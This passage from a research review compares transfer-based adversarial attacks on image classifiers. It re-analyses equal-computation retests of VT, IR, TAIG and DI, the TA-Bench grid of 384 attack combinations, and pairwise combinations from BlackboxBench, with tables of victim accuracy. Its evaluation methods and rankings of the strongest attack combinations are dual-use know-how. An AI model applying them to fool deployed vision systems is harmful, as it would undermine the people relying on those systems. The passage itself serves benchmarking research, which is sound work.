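*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 200 steps for its own attack and for existing attacks without momentum, but only 10 for attacks with momentum, because more would weaken them. The stated aim is to avoid stopping an attack before it reaches its best performance. This is fair in that no attack runs at a length that hurts it, but with one copy per step, some attacks use 200 gradient computations and others use 10.

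Zhao and colleagues made a similar choice in their largest comparison, which covers 23 attacks. They used 10 steps for the momentum attacks and 50 for the other iterative attacks, which comes to 10 gradient computations for MI and 250 for DI. This doesn't affect the equal-copies result, which compares input transformations only with one another. But the gap between DI and MI in the same table (99.0% against 85.7% on DenseNet-121) combines a difference in method with a 25-fold difference in computation.

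An attack's measured success can depend heavily on how many steps it runs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text, with 100 image pairs per model. The average success rate was 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. A test that stopped at 100 steps would have badly underrated the attack, since the average rose another 16 points by step 300. The later changes are harder to interpret. A single image pair moves one model's score by a full point, and the average fell and then partly recovered, so it may have levelled off.

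### Matched baselines for VT, IR and TAIG

Zhao and colleagues gave different transformations the same number of copies. Li and colleagues asked, more narrowly, whether three attacks that average many gradients at every step would work just as well with the same averaging but without the idea each attack was named for.

The three methods are VT, IR (2020) and TAIG (2022). IR penalizes interactions between parts of the alteration, on the theory that an alteration transfers better when its parts do not depend on one another. To compute the penalty, it drops random patches of the alteration. TAIG replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, a technique for explaining which pixels led a model to its prediction. It averages gradients over versions of the image between black and full brightness, and it also adds noise.

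For each attack, Li and colleagues built a matched baseline that kept the random changes to the image and dropped the rest:

| Attack | Idea behind the attack | What the matched baseline does |
|---|---|---|
| VT | Correct the gradient with the "gradient variance" around the previous image | Averages gradients over noisy copies |
| IR | Penalise interactions between parts of the alteration | Averages gradients over copies with some patches of the alteration dropped |
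| TAIG | Use integrated gradients | Averages gradients over darkened, noisy copies |

Each baseline used as many gradient computations per step as the attack it was matched with. For VT, that was about 20 per step, or roughly 2,000 per image over 100 steps. Averaged over the benchmark's ten surrogates, all three baselines were stronger than the published attacks, leaving the victims less accurate. The result was the same when Li and colleagues limited the overall size of the alteration instead of the change to any single pixel. They published these results as plots without numerical values, which clearly show the direction of the differences but not their exact size.

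The consequence is easiest to see if the gain of VT over plain I-FGSM is split in two, with $S$ for the average success rate:

$$S(\text{VT})-S(\text{I-FGSM})=\underbrace{\big[S(\text{averaging})-S(\text{I-FGSM})\big]}_{\text{from noisy copies}}+\underbrace{\big[S(\text{VT})-S(\text{averaging})\big]}_{\text{from the variance correction}}$$

Comparing VT only with one-copy attacks measures the whole sum. Li and colleagues measured the last bracket by itself and found it negative. They conclude that most of the improvement in all three attacks probably comes from the random changes and the averaging, rather than the mechanisms the original papers proposed.

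As shown earlier, when gradients change slowly, the corrected gradient in Wang and He's formula for VT is close to a plain average over noisy copies of the previous image. The baseline averages around the current image, so it uses more recent information. This might explain its advantage over VT, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

Their result is evidence against the need for the more complicated formulas. If a penalty or correction adds nothing to simple averaging, its inventors have not shown that it is responsible for the attack's success. VT still beats MI by a wide margin in Wang and He's tests, though, and the source of the gain doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about success. The retest also doesn't refute the theories behind the three attacks. Dropping random patches may itself produce alterations whose parts depend less on one another, in which case the baseline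 would benefit from the effect that IR's inventors described.

In the VT comparison, Li and colleagues ran VT with its original noise, which ranges up to 1.5 times the perturbation budget, but they describe uniform noise elsewhere in their benchmark as ranging up to the budget itself. They say that the baselines changed images in the same way as the attacks, which suggests that the noise was equal. If it was not, some of the baseline's advantage could come from milder noise. A rerun with both ranges would show whether it does.

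The strength of simple averaging does not seem to be specific to TA-Bench. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, MI with a plain average over random nearby points beat four of six published rivals. Those experiments used different surrogates from TA-Bench and compared mostly newer attacks.

### Whether stripping an attack down is fair

Admix's inventors have the best grounds for complaint, because Zhao and colleagues tested only its mixing step. The published attack also darkens each mixture to several brightness levels, the transformation that SI introduced. Liu and Wang list five such levels among Admix's normal settings, and Xiaosen Wang, that paper's second author, is one of Admix's inventors. Li and colleagues also treat this scaling as an inherent part of Admix. The two retests therefore used the same name for different attacks, and the low scores in Zhao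 and colleagues' table are for mixing alone.

Still, there is a good reason to remove the scaling. If Admix with scaling beats DI without it, the result could come from the mixing or from the scaling. A researcher can isolate the effect of mixing by removing the scaling from Admix or by adding it to DI. Adding it to DI would put Admix at less of a disadvantage, and testing both attacks with scaling and 15 copies each would show whether Admix ranks low because its scaling was removed.

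Another problem is that Zhao and colleagues tested a stripped version of VT. They describe it as averaging over noisy copies, which leaves out the correction from the previous step that Wang and He presented as their contribution. The test by Zhao and colleagues is better understood as comparing noise with resizing than as testing variance tuning. Li and colleagues compared VT's correction with plain averaging over noise. Together, the two studies suggest that the correction adds little to averaging over noise and that resizing works better than noise. But they used different budgets, step counts and victims, and neither ran VT in full against DI with 20 copies.

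Zhao and colleagues partly checked whether their stripped versions were misleading. They combined each attack with a well-known component from another category, for example adding MI to input transformations and DI to momentum rules, and found that the ranking of attacks within each category stayed largely the same. This addresses the complaint that they had removed momentum, but it does not cover Admix's scaling, which belongs to the same category as the mixing.

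### Whom equal copies favour

Giving every attack the same number of copies equalizes the number of gradient computations, but some attacks benefit more from the copies than others. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number from 10 to 101 for their own transformation and five others. Success generally rose with more copies, but some attacks improved only slightly. Their explanation is that additional copies become redundant when they are too similar.

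A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the gradient from one copy contains random variation with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the variation in any two copies has correlation $\rho$. The variance that remains after averaging $N$ copies is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Averaging 20 copies removes less than a tenth of the variance if $\rho=0.9$ and about three quarters if $\rho=0.2$. A transformation whose copies differ strongly could therefore gain more from 20 copies than one whose copies are nearly alike, although lower variance does not guarantee better transfer.

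This gives some attacks an advantage, but not an unfair one, because an attacker who can run 200 gradient computations wants to know which transformation makes the best use of them. The comparison becomes misleading when a paper tests a single number of copies that happens to suit its own attack. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by testing a range, and DI stayed ahead at every number. Liu and colleagues also tested a range, but their main tables use 21 copies for every attack. That may put OPS at a disadvantage, since Liang and colleagues ran it with 200. Liu and colleagues did not test DI, even though it had won the earlier comparison with equal copies.

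SI is a more awkward case because its design has to change before it can sensibly use 20 copies. A sixth brightness level after the original five would reduce the brightest pixel from 255 to 8. Zhao and colleagues instead drew a random brightness factor between 0.1 and 1, which means that they tested a variant of SI.

The other settings may also have affected the ranking. Zhao and colleagues applied DI's resizing with a probability of 0.7, while the usual value, which Liu and Wang also list, is 0.5. More frequent resizing probably gives more varied copies, so DI may have done slightly better than it would have at 0.5. VT normally uses 20 noisy copies and Admix 15. No one has shown that the noise range or mixing strength that works best with those numbers also works best with five. Li and colleagues tuned several other attacks on 500 separate images but kept the original settings for VT, IR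 and TAIG. The lack of tuning probably doesn't explain why the baselines won, because they weren't specially tuned either, but a tuned VT might catch up.

Equal copies are not always equal cost, either. With 20 random points per step, PGN computes 40 gradients and AFA computes 80. And two attacks with the same total can spend it differently. For 200 gradient computations, an attacker can take 200 steps with one copy, 40 steps with five or 10 steps with 20. Momentum attacks would probably do best with few steps and many copies, since extra steps weaken them. A fairer test would fix the total $C$ and let each attack use its best division:

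$$S^*(C)=\max_{T\times N\times k\,\le\,C} S(T,N)$$

Researchers could then plot $S^*$ against $C$ for each attack. If one curve lies above another everywhere, the choice of budget doesn't affect which attack is better. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how much computing power the attacker has. To avoid favouring attacks with more settings to try, the researchers would have to choose the division on images and victims not used for the final scores.

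### Responses from the retested attacks' inventors

Neither Wang and He nor the inventors of IR and TAIG appear to have published a direct reply to the retests. The nearest thing to a response is the 2026 review co-written by Xiaosen Wang, who also co-wrote the papers on VT and Admix. In it, Wang and colleagues describe unfair comparisons as a problem for the whole field, and give as an example that several gradient-based attacks newer than VT do not outperform VT.

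Liu and Wang went further and ran a test with equal computation. Their method, LI-Boost, averages gradients over slightly shifted versions of the alteration, so its gain, like VT's, might come from the extra gradient computations. They ran plain MI for 300 steps, which takes as many gradient computations as ten steps with 30 copies. MI's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

This shows that extra computation does not automatically help an attack. It is a weak test of LI-Boost, though, because Zhao and colleagues had already found that momentum attacks can get worse after about ten steps, so MI was likely to do badly with 300. MI has no random element, so 30 copies of its image would all give the same gradient, and the only way to use more computation without changing MI is to run more steps. A matched baseline in Li and colleagues' sense would add noise or resizing to MI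 and run ten steps with 30 copies at each step.

Liu and Wang's main tables still use each attack's original number of copies. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, VT reached 50.0% and DI 46.0%. Zhao and colleagues reversed a similar lead by giving DI 20 copies, as many as VT. SIA, a newer transformation, scored 77.5% in the same test with 20 copies. Without a run of DI at 20 copies, readers cannot tell how much of SIA's 31.5-point lead over DI comes from the better transformation and how much from the extra computation.

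## A grid search over combinations of attack components

Even when two attacks are given the same number of gradient computations, a comparison still requires choosing a base attack to test them on. The choice matters because variance tuning added far less to MI on Inception-v4 when MI already had three input transformations. A test on a plain base attack alone therefore can't show whether older components would have produced the same gain.

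Li and colleagues raised this objection against much of the literature and built TA-Bench partly to find a better base attack. They tested combinations of existing input transformations and momentum rules, picked the strongest, and inserted other published methods into it. They compare this with computer vision, where researchers who propose a new network often train it with several good techniques at once. Developers of transfer attacks had mostly tested attack techniques one at a time.

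### Ten surrogates, ninety pairs

TA-Bench contains code for more than 30 attacks. The grid search used ten image classifiers: five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B) and Mixer-B, which uses neither convolution nor attention. With each model as the surrogate in turn, an attack $a$ received 90 accuracy figures, one for each pair of surrogate $s$ and victim $v$, and its rank depended on their average:

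$$\bar A(a)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s}\;\frac{1}{9}\sum_{v\neq s}\mathrm{acc}(a,s,v)$$

Li and colleagues used 5,000 images that every victim model classified correctly before the attack, so accuracy starts at 100% and any loss comes from the attack. Results below use a perturbation budget of 8 and 100 steps unless stated otherwise.

### From 1,024 settings to 384

The search covered ten choices with two options each. One is the starting point, which is the unaltered image for I-FGSM and a random one for PGD. Six are input transformations (UN, DP, DI, TI, SI and Admix), each on or off. The last three are the momentum rules MI, NI and pre-gradient PI. Ten two-way choices give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ settings, and two exclusion rules reduce them:

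- An attack uses at most one momentum rule. Three on-or-off switches allow eight settings, but only four remain: none, MI, NI or PI. This halves the total to 512.
- Admix always comes with SI, as in its published form. Of the four settings for these two transformations, three remain: neither, SI alone, or both. This leaves 384.

The same total follows from multiplying the remaining options:

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{I-FGSM or PGD}}\times\underbrace{4}_{\text{momentum}}\times\underbrace{3}_{\text{SI and Admix}}\times\underbrace{2^4}_{\text{UN, DP, DI, TI}}=384$$

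Li and colleagues do not state how many combinations they tested. The total of 384 is calculated from their rules and assumes that they named every component they tried, although their list ends in "etc." Their main figure plots the combinations in order of strength, and an appendix gives exact scores for the ten strongest and ten weakest. All twenty follow the rules, and the top ten include all six versions of the winning set of transformations (three momentum rules, each with two starting points), as a complete grid would. These results are consistent with a total of 384 but do not confirm it.

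Two further rules limited the cost. Every transformation produced one copy per step, and every component kept its default settings. The grid would then have required

$$384\times10\ \text{surrogates}\times5{,}000\ \text{images}\times100\ \text{steps}=1.92\ \text{billion}$$

gradient computations, again by calculation and not by the paper's own account. Liu and Wang's timings, from a different set-up, imply about 0.007 seconds for each. At that speed, the grid would take around five months on hardware that processed one image after another. With 20 copies per step it would take more than eight years.

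The one-copy rule also means that every combination in the grid uses 100 gradient computations per image, so none can do better just by using more.

### The strongest combination

The winner combines noise, dropped patches, resizing and shifting with the pre-gradient momentum rule: UN-DP-DI-TI-PI.

| Attack | Average victim accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 91.84% |
| I-FGSM | 91.58% |
| I-FGSM with UN | 89.32% |
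| I-FGSM with SI | 88.26% |
| I-FGSM with MI | 87.64% |
| UN, DP, DI, TI and PI | 42.42% |
| The same transformations with NI | 42.45% |
| The same transformations with MI | 42.46% |
| UN, DP, DI, TI and PI, plus SI | 43.12% |
| UN, DP, DI, TI and PI, plus SI and Admix | 44.11% |

The combination lowers accuracy by 49 points compared with I-FGSM, while UN, SI and MI each lower it by less than 4 points on their own. DI, TI and DP are not among the ten weakest attacks, so each must have done better alone than MI did, but the appendix doesn't list their individual scores.

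The momentum rules PI, NI and MI differ by 0.04 points, which is too little to rank them. Li and colleagues also ran the grid with a limit on the overall size of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel. The same combination won again, with NI only 0.01 points behind. Some results from this second grid appear in two of their tables with slightly different values, 92.61% and 92.31% for I-FGSM, and 55.46% and 55.61% for the best combination. These discrepancies are much larger than the gaps of a few hundredths of a point between momentum rules.

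The choice of transformations mattered far more. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' conclusion in their 2026 review that attacks based on input transformations often outperform those that change the gradient rule.

### Why more components usually helped

Li and colleagues report that adding transformations generally strengthened an attack, but they say little about why. One likely reason is that the transformations vary different things. DI changes the size of objects, TI changes their position and UN changes the fine texture, while DP prevents the attack from relying on any one region of the alteration. An alteration that survives all four probably depends less on the details of one surrogate than one that survives only shifting.

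The length of the attack also helps. With one copy per step, a 100-step attack computes gradients for 100 differently transformed images. MI keeps a running total of these gradients, so the update at step 50 depends on 50 random copies, and the attack averages over time instead of within a step.

This does not require momentum, since steps in opposite directions also cancel when an attack simply moves pixels back and forth. With the limit on overall size, the four transformations without momentum reached 56.09%, half a point behind the best attack. Momentum helped more with the usual limit per pixel. The version without it is missing from the ten strongest attacks, so it must have left victims at least 43.37% accurate, about a point above the best attack.

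### Why SI and Admix did not help

The exceptions were SI and Admix. SI alone improved on I-FGSM for all ten surrogates. Added to the winning combination, it raised average victim accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12% according to the paper's text, or 43.28% according to its appendix. The mean hides large differences between surrogates:

| Surrogate | Best combination | With SI added | Effect of SI on the attack |
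|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 42.92% | Weaker by 7.2 points |
| VGG-19 | 48.33% | 50.12% | Weaker by 1.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 58.62% | 60.55% | Weaker by 1.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98% | 44.00% | Stronger by 9.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64% | 32.47% | Stronger by 1.2 |
| ViT-B | 32.74% | 36.74% | Weaker by 4.0 |
| DeiT-B | 36.58% | 39.57% | Weaker by 3.0 |
| BEiT-B | 33.72% | 35.94% | Weaker by 2.2 |
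| Swin-B | 45.24% | 46.16% | Weaker by 0.9 |
| Mixer-B | 46.60% | 44.30% | Stronger by 2.3 |

Adding SI helps when the surrogate is EfficientNetV2-M and hurts when it is ResNet-50, so the average across surrogates is a poor guide for an attacker who has only one of these models. A paper that tested only ResNet-50, a common choice of surrogate, would have found SI clearly harmful here.

Li and colleagues link the problem to DP. They suggest that dropping patches while also scaling or mixing changes the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training images, which would make the gradient a poor guide to how models treat normal images. But DP removes patches of the alteration and leaves the original picture in their place, so it moves the image closer to a normal photograph. Darkening and noise seem a more likely cause. At SI's lowest brightness level, a pixel value of 240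 becomes 15. If the attack adds UN's noise after this step (the paper doesn't specify the order), that value may change by up to 8 in either direction, enough to hide much of the picture.

Comparing UN-DI-TI-PI with and without SI would help decide between these explanations. Both attacks are in the grid, but the printed tables include neither. On blackboxbenchmark's *leaderboard cifar10*, a public ranking that uses the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, adding SI to MI, DI and TI raised the average success rate over nine models, including the surrogate, from 60.8% to 65.7%. Adding TI to MI and DI had changed it from 61.0% to 60.8%. So scaling can help an attack that already resizes and shifts images. But this combination contains neither DP nor UN, so the result fits both explanations, and it may not carry over to ImageNet's larger images.

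### Other methods on the strong base attack

The second stage of TA-Bench compared methods that change the gradient computation or the surrogate. Li and colleagues added each one to plain I-FGSM and then to UN-DP-DI-TI-PI. They evaluated VT, IR and TAIG separately, against the matched baselines described earlier.

On plain I-FGSM, the clear winner was NAA (2022), which estimates how much each unit in a middle layer contributes to the prediction and alters the image to disrupt those contributions. On the strong base attack, its advantage disappeared. These are the average victim accuracies over all ten surrogates:

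| Method inserted | Plain base, budget 8 | Strong base, budget 8 | Plain base, budget 16 | Strong base, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% | 83.71% | 22.73% |
| TAP (2018) | 91.25% | 51.54% | 80.46% | 25.85% |
| ILA++ (2020) | 79.85% | 41.50% | 63.32% | 18.54% |
| FIA (2021) | 80.07% | 54.14% | 64.15% | 36.55% |
| NAA (2022) | 72.65% | 42.60% | 44.67% | 22.93% |

NAA improved plain I-FGSM by 19 points but did not improve the strong base. FIA, which also targets the internal features that matter most to the prediction, improved I-FGSM by 11.5 points but made the strong base 11.7 points worse. ILA++ takes an image that another attack has altered and pushes its internal features further in the same direction. It would have looked only as good as FIA in a comparison limited to I-FGSM, but it scores almost 13 points higher on the strong base. Its gain there is small at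 a budget of 8 but reaches 4.2 points at 16.

NAA probably adds little because its effect overlaps with that of the input transformations. NAA tries to disrupt features that other models also use, and the transformations already reduce the attack's dependence on one model's details. There was still room for improvement, since victims classified 42% of the images correctly and other methods reduced that figure much further. NAA's effect also varied by source model. Adding it to the strong base lowered victim accuracy from 46.60% to 41.28% with Mixer-B, but raised it from 35.70% to 38.04% with ResNet-50.

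### Methods that gained from the stronger base

Three methods that change how the gradient passes through the surrogate kept an advantage, which in some cases grew. SGM (2020) lets more of the gradient flow through skip connections, which carry information around a group of layers. PNA (2022) leaves a transformer's attention mechanism out of the backward pass. SE (2021) treats each successive layer of a transformer as a separate classifier and attacks them all together. None of the three works on every architecture, so their results need to be compared separately for each surrogate. LinBP (2020) computes the backward pass as if some activation functions were linear. It is included because its results differed so much between surrogates.

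| Method and surrogate | Plain base: without → with the method | Strong base: without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| SGM, ResNet-50 | 87.79% → 72.56% | 35.70% → 31.97% |
| SGM, EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% → 79.64% | 52.98% → 27.82% |
| SGM, Swin-B | 94.81% → 90.55% | 45.24% → 24.27% |
| PNA, DeiT-B | 90.28% → 87.14% | 36.58% → 19.76% |
| SE, DeiT-B | 90.28% → 89.18% | 36.58% → 18.61% |
| SE, ViT-B | 90.28% → 90.15% | 32.74% → 35.93% |
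| LinBP, ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% → 89.05% | 33.64% → 18.81% |
| LinBP, EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% → 96.96% | 52.98% → 90.10% |

SE from DeiT-B produced the lowest accuracy of any attack in this stage, yet on the plain base it improved I-FGSM by only 1.1 points. When Li and colleagues limited the overall size of the alteration instead, SE did worse than plain I-FGSM on every surrogate they tried. On the strong base with the same limit, SE from DeiT-B lowered accuracy from 51.06% to 32.28%. A weak base attack can therefore lead researchers to underrate a useful method as well as overrate a redundant one. This is a reason not to screen methods on the plain base first, since a researcher who discarded whatever failed there would have discarded SE.

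SE doesn't always help, though. It weakened the strong base when attacking from ViT-B, which has the same architecture as DeiT-B but different training. LinBP's effect varied even more. Its gain from ConvNeXt-B exceeded the other gains, but it made the attack from EfficientNetV2-M almost ineffective, with victim accuracy rising from 52.98% back to 90.10%.

Three years earlier, *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) had already combined LinBP with stronger base attacks. It reported that LinBP worked better with DI plus momentum, and with a version of PGD that adds randomness at every step, than with I-FGSM. Testing stronger bases is good practice, but a higher success rate for the whole attack doesn't by itself show how much LinBP contributes. To judge that, a reader also needs results for the stronger base attack without LinBP.

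SGM has the most consistent record of the four. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) also reports that SGM improved transfer in almost all cases across residual networks, transformers, Inception models and networks designed by automated search. On TA-Bench, SGM's gain on the strong base ranged from 3.7 points with ResNet-50 to 25.2 points with EfficientNetV2-M.

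Li and colleagues also credit PNA with the best worst case, because victim models were only 31.50% accurate even with its least effective surrogate. This comparison favours PNA, which they ran from only four transformers, while they ran the strong base from all ten models. The strong base's worst result was 58.62%, from Inception-v3, but its worst result on PNA's four surrogates was 45.24%. PNA therefore leads by 14 points when both attacks use the same surrogates, compared with 27 when the strong base's other surrogates are included.

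### An almost complete reversal among trained surrogates

The last group of methods changes the surrogate before the attack begins. Li and colleagues used only ResNet-50 for these because the available code uses only that model.

| Surrogate | Plain base | Strong base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA (2021), adversarially trained | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA (2022), trained to push altered images away from normal ones | 48.55% | 51.10% |
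| MoreBayesian (2023), random weights around a trained centre | 63.40% | 27.09% |
| LGV (2022), models collected during further training | 74.84% | 31.82% |

RFA and DRA were far ahead with I-FGSM. With the strong base, both did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50, and the added transformations made DRA do worse than it had with I-FGSM.

Comparing surrogates only on the strong base may be unfair to RFA and DRA, because Li and colleagues chose that base for its results with ordinary surrogates. If each surrogate is instead given the better of its two base attacks, victim accuracy is 43.00% with RFA, 48.55% with DRA, 35.70% with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 27.09% with MoreBayesian, which still leads. The order is the same as on the strong base, so the choice of base attack does not explain MoreBayesian's lead. RFA's value does depend on the perturbation budget. It is redundant or harmful at the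 other budget but clearly useful at 16, where RFA with the strong base left victims 9.67% accurate, against 15.30% for the ordinary surrogate.

MoreBayesian replaces the surrogate's fixed weights with a probability distribution. At each step, the attacker draws slightly different weights and computes the gradient on the resulting model, so the alteration can't depend too closely on one exact set. In a follow-up, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, added random noise to the image as well. With $M$ draws of weights $w_j$ and $S$ draws of noise $e_k$, the attack looks for the alteration $\Delta$ that maximises

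$$\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{w_j}(x+\Delta+e_k),\,y\big)$$

In a version of MoreBayesian that needs no further training, varying both the weights and the image increased average success by 17.05% over varying the weights alone. Noise on the image is similar to UN, one of the transformations in the strong base. The result suggests that randomizing the weights and randomizing the image reduce different kinds of dependence on the surrogate, which would explain why MoreBayesian kept its lead and RFA did not.

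The four people who built TA-Bench also invented MoreBayesian, so they had an interest in the outcome. Several details suggest that they didn't tilt the benchmark towards their own work. Some of them also invented LinBP and ILA++, and LinBP did badly with several surrogates. They drew only one set of weights per step, so MoreBayesian got no additional gradient computations during the attack, although this count leaves out the computation used for training beforehand. Their code is public. Still, a test by people with no connection to any of the methods would be stronger evidence.

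With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the strong combination also outperformed seven methods that train a separate network to produce altered images in one pass. It reduced the victim models' average accuracy to 31.14%, compared with 52.91% for the best of the seven.

### Single components in later papers

Li and colleagues recommended that researchers consider a stronger base attack such as theirs, but recent papers still often add a new method to one older component at a time. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) does this with five transformations. Its method raised average success by 20.3% with TI, by 11.4% to 11.7% with DI, SI and Admix, and by 4.2% with SSA. In the 2023 tests by Ge and colleagues, TI was the weakest of these five transformations and SSA the strongest. The method therefore gained least on what was probably the strongest base, and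 these five results don't show how much it would add to a combination like TA-Bench's.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) also pairs its method with five transformations, one at a time, and runs nearly every attack for ten steps. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) works with PGD, MI, VT with momentum and one other gradient rule, also for ten steps, and adds some methods that vary the surrogate. Testing components one at a time has the advantage of showing a method's effect without interference from four others. Extra computation is a weak objection to the stronger base, because with one copy per step, UN-DP-DI-TI-PI takes no more gradient computations than I-FGSM run for the same number of steps.

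### What the default settings may have hidden

The 384 attacks combine components, each fixed at one strength. Inventors usually choose a component's default values for use alone or with one or two others, so milder values may work better when several transformations act at once. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples (2024)* makes the same point about targeted attacks, where a component tuned by itself may give poor results when combined with others.

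In the second stage of TA-Bench, Li and colleagues chose which middle layer NAA should attack for each base attack individually, using 500 separate images. For all ten surrogates, the best layer was deeper with the strong base than with I-FGSM. In ViT-B it moved from layer 4 to layer 10. Reusing the layers chosen for I-FGSM would therefore have weakened NAA on the strong base. The grid search included no comparable adjustment for the input transformations.

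This limits how far the negative result for SI and Admix generalizes. If the combined changes to the image were too strong, as Li and colleagues suspect, then weaker brightness scaling or fewer dropped patches might have restored SI's benefit. Their experiment shows only that SI at its default strength does not help this combination on average.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might find better combinations, but they left it for later because of the computation required. For example, if UN, DP, DI and TI could each be off or at one of three strengths, these four would have $4^4=256$ settings instead of 16. The grid would grow from 384 attacks to 6,144, and the gradient computations from 1.9 billion to almost 31 billion.

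### What the exclusion rules may have missed

The restriction to one momentum rule probably excluded little of value. NI and PI already keep MI's running total, so adding MI to either would change nothing. Combining NI with PI would require a new rule for where to compute the gradient, since each specifies a different point. The grid does omit momentum components that can be combined with these rules. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) introduces one that initializes the running total with a few preliminary steps before the attack, and it works with both MI and NI.

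Results in the same paper suggest that the near tie between momentum rules is not general. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a combination of input transformations, average success over seven models, including the surrogate, was 73.2% for MI and 69.7% for NI. Adding VT reversed the order, with 81.7% for the MI version and 83.2% for the NI version. These gaps of 3.5 and 1.5 points are much larger than TA-Bench's 0.04 points. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the choice of momentum rule can evidently matter in combinations outside the grid.

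Tying Admix to SI had a clearer drawback, because the search didn't test whether mixing in another image helps when the picture keeps its normal brightness. Adding Admix to SI weakened the best combination by a further 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on which of the two reported SI scores is used, but mixing alone might have behaved differently. Testing it would have taken 128 more attacks.

The one-copy rule could also have affected the ranking of the combinations. Some transformations gain more from extra copies than others, so the best combination with 20 copies per step might not be UN-DP-DI-TI-PI. SI is again the most likely to be affected, because TA-Bench picks one of its five brightness levels at random, so most steps use only a darkened picture.

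An attacker could also lower average victim accuracy from 42.42% to 41.01% by using the best of the ten tabulated combinations for each surrogate, instead of one combination for all of them. Almost two thirds of that drop comes from adding SI when the surrogate is EfficientNetV2-M. The 41.01% figure is a best case, because the combinations are chosen and scored on the same victims. The original ranking has the same problem.

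A complete grid could show what each component contributes, as well as which attack scored highest. Half of the 384 attacks use UN, which makes 192 pairs that differ only in UN. Averaging the score difference over those pairs would measure what noise contributes across many base attacks, and the spread would show where it helps or hurts. Among the attacks without Admix, 128 pairs differ only in SI. The printed tables give exact scores for only 20 of the 384 combinations, so most of these comparisons require the unpublished scores or a new run of the public code.

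## Pairwise combinations and automated search

A grid like TA-Bench's soon becomes too large to run as components are added. With 15 on-or-off components it would have 32,768 settings, and with 48 it would have about 281 trillion. Some researchers have handled larger collections by combining attacks only two at a time, since 15 attacks form 105 pairs. Others have used an algorithm to choose which combinations to try.

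### Fifteen attacks in pairs

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, tested 98 pairs of untargeted attacks. They used 15 of the benchmark's 30 transfer attacks, drawn from four families: input transformations, gradient rules, attacks on internal features and changes to the surrogate. They left out incompatible pairs, which must be the other seven of the 105 possible pairs.

Pairs were generally stronger than single attacks. SIA was the best partner. Pairs that included it averaged a 75.1% success rate and, with a few exceptions, beat pairs without it. The top pair, at 78.5%, joined SIA to an ensemble method that combines the raw scores of several surrogates. SIA with CWA, another ensemble method, came second at 77.1%.

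These two pairs had an advantage over most of the others because an ensemble uses several separately trained models. An attacker with only one surrogate can't use either pair. An attacker with several surrogates could also combine them with a different transformation, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble is SIA's best partner when resources are equal.

Zheng and colleagues were surprised that SIA worked better with ensembles than with LGV or MoreBayesian, which draw many variants of one surrogate. They suggest that SIA's heavily altered images are less natural inputs for these variants than for fully trained models. A simpler explanation is that separately trained models differ more from one another than variants of one surrogate do. MoreBayesian worked well with four transformations at once on TA-Bench, so its weaker result with SIA doesn't extend to all transformations.

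They advise starting with the strongest single attack and adding a partner that suits it. This advice would have worked poorly on TA-Bench, where NAA was the strongest method on the plain base but added nothing to the strong base. They expect groups of three or four attacks to do even better than pairs, but did not test them. The same 15 attacks form 455 triplets and 1,365 groups of four.

### When gains add up

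Zheng and colleagues describe most transfer attacks as "orthogonal", meaning that they change different parts of the procedure and are easy to combine. That is a statement about code. For a comparison, the word should mean something stricter: each component adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Checking this takes four success rates, for the base attack alone, with component $A$, with component $B$ and with both:

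$$I=S(A+B)-S(A)-S(B)+S(\text{base})$$

If $I$ is zero, the gains add up. If it is negative, the components overlap or interfere with each other, and if it is positive, they help each other. The 75.1% average for SIA's pairs gives only the first term of $I$, so it can't show which of these cases applies.

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, report all four rates for two small changes to seven attacks. One is a schedule that makes early steps larger than late ones. The other, called a dual example, is a second altered image that the attack updates alongside the first. They used VGG-16 as the surrogate, 10,000 images, a budget of 16 and ten steps. These are the average success rates with a logarithmic schedule, with $I$ calculated from them:

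| Base attack | Neither | Schedule | Dual example | Both | $I$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 35.9% | 48.9% | 50.6% | +1.9 |
| MI | 55.6% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 60.7% | +3.3 |
| NI | 57.4% | 58.6% | 59.3% | 62.5% | +2.0 |
| Patch-wise attack | 60.2% | 60.8% | 62.8% | 56.6% | −6.8 |
| EMI | 65.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 63.8% | −3.4 |
| VT with momentum | 69.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 77.9% | −1.7 |
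| MI with preliminary steps | 60.7% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 66.8% | +3.0 |

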